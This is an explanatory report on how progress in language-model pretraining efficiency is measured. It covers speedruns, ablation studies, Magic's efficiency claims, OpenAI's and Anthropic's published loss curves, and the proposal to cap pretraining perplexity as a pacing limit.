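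Both speedrun records that changed the final learning rate raised it. Speedruns are short, and Bergsma and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate to zero worsens results in very short runs, so these records may not conflict with the evidence for decay to zero.

In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger improvement than all the others since January 2025 combined. He used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of the tokens that follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations of the preceding tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

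The hints help most where a passage has occurred before. The test text includes parts of *Moby-Dick* and other works that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on these passages was 3.4 to 4.6, a typical probability of 1 to 3% for the correct token. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, a probability of 83 to 97%. But most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases. Training stops when the average loss reaches a target, so every token that the table predicts well leaves less for the network to learn, and training can stop sooner.

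The sixfold saving in training compute may not carry over to large models. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has already memorized many repeated passages, so hints would probably help it less. The trained model also needs the table at inference time. The rule C ≈ 6ND omits the work of building and searching the table, so a comparison in FLOP would understate the resources used.

Another drawback of a fixed target for forecasting is that the winning run gets shorter as methods improve. It is now about 400 times shorter than in 2024, so the contest tests ideas at a shrinking scale even as laboratories train larger models. The startup Magic used speedruns to try out ideas quickly, but its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones.

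### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Comparing years requires separating the effect of better training methods from that of better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this by training combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages popular on Reddit. The newest datasets were far larger and used trained classifiers to select useful text.

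Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing losses would have been unfair, because a model has an advantage on test text that resembles its training text. They repeated runs with different random seeds because benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 through better data and 3.7 through better model recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the factors gives a total reduction of about 44 times, or 1.9 times per year. Recipes alone gave about 1.24 times per year.

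The learning-rate schedule is only one part of the recipe, which also includes the architecture, optimizer, initial weights and other settings. The schedule's own contribution was therefore probably well below 3.7, although the experiment did not measure it.

Patel and Han think research on models contributed mainly by making much larger runs possible, through preventing unstable training and spreading the work over many chips. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit, so they warn against concluding that the research mattered little. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it many times.

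### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a given loss.

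Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Normalization, which keeps the network's internal signals at a steady size, and the choice of optimizer mattered most. Common learning-rate schedules differed negligibly. This doesn't rule out the gain of roughly 16% from decaying the learning rate to zero in a much larger model, because an effect that small is hard to measure beside the others.

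The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for replacing an LSTM (an older kind of network) with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of individual inventions, including schedules, may therefore greatly overestimate the combined gain.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes to test whether the gains from four modern changes grew with compute. They reversed all four together: the learning-rate schedule, the normalization, the way the network represents word order, and the function applied inside each layer. Reversing them barely changed the slope of the frontier. This supports the view that schedules shift the frontier by a constant factor, though the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

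The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew quickly as reducible loss fell, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's for another 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

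These large multipliers are uncertain because they come from extending the curves far beyond the experiments. The factor of 3.7 also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule closely. The refitted Chinchilla formula gave a factor of only about 2 for Gopher, even though its budget was nearly 40 times larger, because Gopher's balance of model size and data was less extreme than the rule recommended.

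The measured rate of progress can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose each year's model is a mixture-of-experts transformer trained with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. But it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured growth against that baseline is zero. The 63% growth involves no new inventions and arises only because the LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets grow.

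A laboratory that compares only its last two models avoids most of this problem, but still has to choose the amount of compute at which to compare them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 recipe is 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 recipe might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, which would make the 2026 recipe 2.5 times as efficient.

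The larger figure is what the company saved on the model it actually trained. The smaller one is more useful for predicting progress if compute stops growing. The two figures would be equal for a schedule that shifts the whole frontier by a constant factor.

### Magic's comparison with open models

Magic reported in September 2026 that its pretraining recipe was more than 10 times as efficient as those of the leading open models. It measured each model's loss in bits per byte on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Losses per token can't be compared directly because the models divide text into different tokens. For example, a model with a loss of 0.90 nats per token and 4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.325 bits per byte. Another, with 0.95 nats per token and 4.4 bytes per token, has 0.311, so it predicts the text better despite its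 higher loss per token.

Magic fitted curves of loss against compute to its own models and used them to estimate how much compute those models would need to match each open model. The table shows how many times more compute each open model used, with compute calculated as 6ND.

| Open model | Training FLOP | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 48 | 45 | 127 |
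| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.55 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 × 10²⁴ | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 47 | 35 | 15 |

For private code, the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro needs no extrapolation because a Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP had the same loss, 0.202 bits per byte. Magic also asked another company, Fireworks, to check the open models' figures, and removed test documents that overlapped with its training text.

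But part of the gap may come from how DeepSeek divided its compute between model size and training tokens. V4 Pro has about 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 tokens per active parameter. Training a smaller model for this long takes extra compute to reach a given loss, but the model then needs less compute to run. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a dense model with the same parameter and token counts uses about three times the compute of the best fixed-size run with the same loss. The formula is only a rough guide to mixture-of-experts models, and Magic does not report the sizes or token counts of its own models. If Magic chose them to minimize training compute, though, a large part of its advantage over V4 Pro reflects a different aim rather than a better training recipe.

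The rest could come from the training text as much as from the training method. Magic builds models for programming and AI research, and its main tests cover similar material. It attributes its progress to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but gives no figure for any schedule.

Magic tests each change to its training recipe by training three models that span a factor of 100 in compute, and keeps the change only if the fitted curve suggests a benefit at large scale. This is a better test than a speedrun's, but the measured gain still depends heavily on the baseline. The new recipe is 505 times as efficient as Magic's own recipe from late 2024, which was far behind the open models, so much of the gain came from catching up with them.

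### OpenAI's loss by date

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that developers would use such figures to agree on common limits to the pace of AI progress.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased one. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few models after February 2026. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*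 (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

According to 机器之心, the log-perplexity fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The equivalent increase in compute depends on the irreducible loss for this text, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, the fall is equivalent to using 9 times as much compute if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and 62 times as much if it is 0.6. The exponent may also be different for code.

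One can still say something about the acceleration. Call the compute multiplied by any gains in efficiency the effective compute, and let g be its yearly growth rate on a natural logarithmic scale. By the frontier formula, the loss falls each year by about

γ(L − E)g.

As the loss L approaches E, the same growth in effective compute lowers L by less. So if γ and E stayed the same, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown more than 7 times as fast after the break as before it.

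The slow period looks as odd as the fast one. At a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year means that effective compute grew by only 33% a year if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and by 61% if it is 0.6. The effective compute of Patel and Han's small models grew by about 88% a year from better recipes and data alone. These rough figures suggest that before 2026 OpenAI either did not apply everything researchers had learned or chose to train smaller models.

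In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The company could then quickly use computing capacity it already had. Steady research could therefore produce a flat line followed by a steep one. The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact, and it fits the pattern of releases well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model.

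Plotting loss by date can't separate gains in training efficiency from increases in compute, because compute, text and training recipe all change from one model to the next. If a new model's loss corresponds to 10 times the effective compute of the last, the laboratory may have used 10 times the FLOP with the old recipe, or 2.5 times the FLOP with better text and a better recipe each contributing a factor of 2. Both would put the same point on the graph. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training FLOP in place of dates. That would isolate the effect of compute, but the effects of text and recipe would still be mixed together.

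The test may also distort the trend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would affect the loss per token unless the company corrected for it. The held-out set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov examined this in November 2026, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by testing 19 open models only on text newer than any of them. Losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, so the use of code may not matter much. OpenAI's models could still differ in this respect.

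### Anthropic's figures and the limits of loss

Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company used its own text and units.

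Anthropic's curve also steepened, but by less than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. This estimate is cruder than METR's because it uses only the end points of each period. It also includes an unreleased model.

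According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less. Compute was probably not the main cause of that growth. Anthropic did not publish the compute for each model, so outsiders can't calculate the efficiency gain.

The table compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

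| Model | Pretraining loss, company's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. o3 also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss. Progress in pretraining is therefore a poor measure of total progress, and a gain in pretraining efficiency doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability.

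Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. By this estimate, about half of the progress (35 to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

A company can also change its reported loss by changing the learning-rate schedule. According to 机器之心, one of Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss is that a developer could alter the decay at the end of pretraining to get a higher loss without making the finished model worse. In the 8-billion-parameter models of Yano and colleagues, leaving out the decay raised the pretraining loss by 6.4% without lowering the score after fine-tuning. OpenAI's unreleased model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, only 3.8% below GPT-6.2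 Astra's. If the effect is similar in much larger models, leaving out the decay could therefore hide more than the difference between these two models.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes more ways to distort the measure. In an extreme example, a model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. Changing the tokenizer or training objective could have a subtler effect, and it might be hard to tell whether the company made the change in good faith. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors inspect the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

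They also worry about efficiency gains that would not appear in any published loss. Under a limit on loss, a company could keep finding better training recipes without using them in a large run. Its reported loss would stay flat while its potential for a sudden advance grew. They still support the proposal as one part of a broader system of limits.

### What a fair comparison needs

Luo, Sun and colleagues found that the training schedule and the training text can affect each other's benefits. To learn how much of a year's progress came from a new schedule and how much from new text, a laboratory therefore has to train models on all four combinations of old and new schedule and text.

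The laboratory should test all four combinations on the same text, which should not appear in either training set. The text should include several kinds of writing, so that neither training set has an advantage from resembling it. If the tokenizers differ, the laboratory should measure loss per byte.

In a fair comparison, every run finishes its schedule, and the old recipe gets as much tuning as the new one, including its own peak learning rate.

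The laboratory should repeat this at several compute budgets and report which budget each multiplier refers to. Four budgets, each 10 times the last, would cover a factor of 1,000. If the largest budget is C, one run per combination at each budget takes about 4.4C. Trying two more peak learning rates at the three smaller budgets adds 0.9C, for a total of 5.3C. With a top budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the total is less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's training compute. At the scale of the largest models, testing one change this way would take the compute of more than five full runs, so the result at that scale will nearly always be extrapolated.

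A comparison also has to state how it measures the resources used. FLOP is the natural choice for comparing training efficiency, and hours on a stated machine for comparing speed. It should also state whether the total includes filtering the text, generating artificial text and tuning the recipe. Kaplan points out that laboratories need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning, even when a single pretraining run needs relatively little.

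Developers could make their loss curves much more informative without running new experiments. If OpenAI and Anthropic listed each model's training FLOP, active parameters, training tokens and final learning rate beside its loss, outsiders could adjust for compute and model size and tell which models had finished learning-rate decay.
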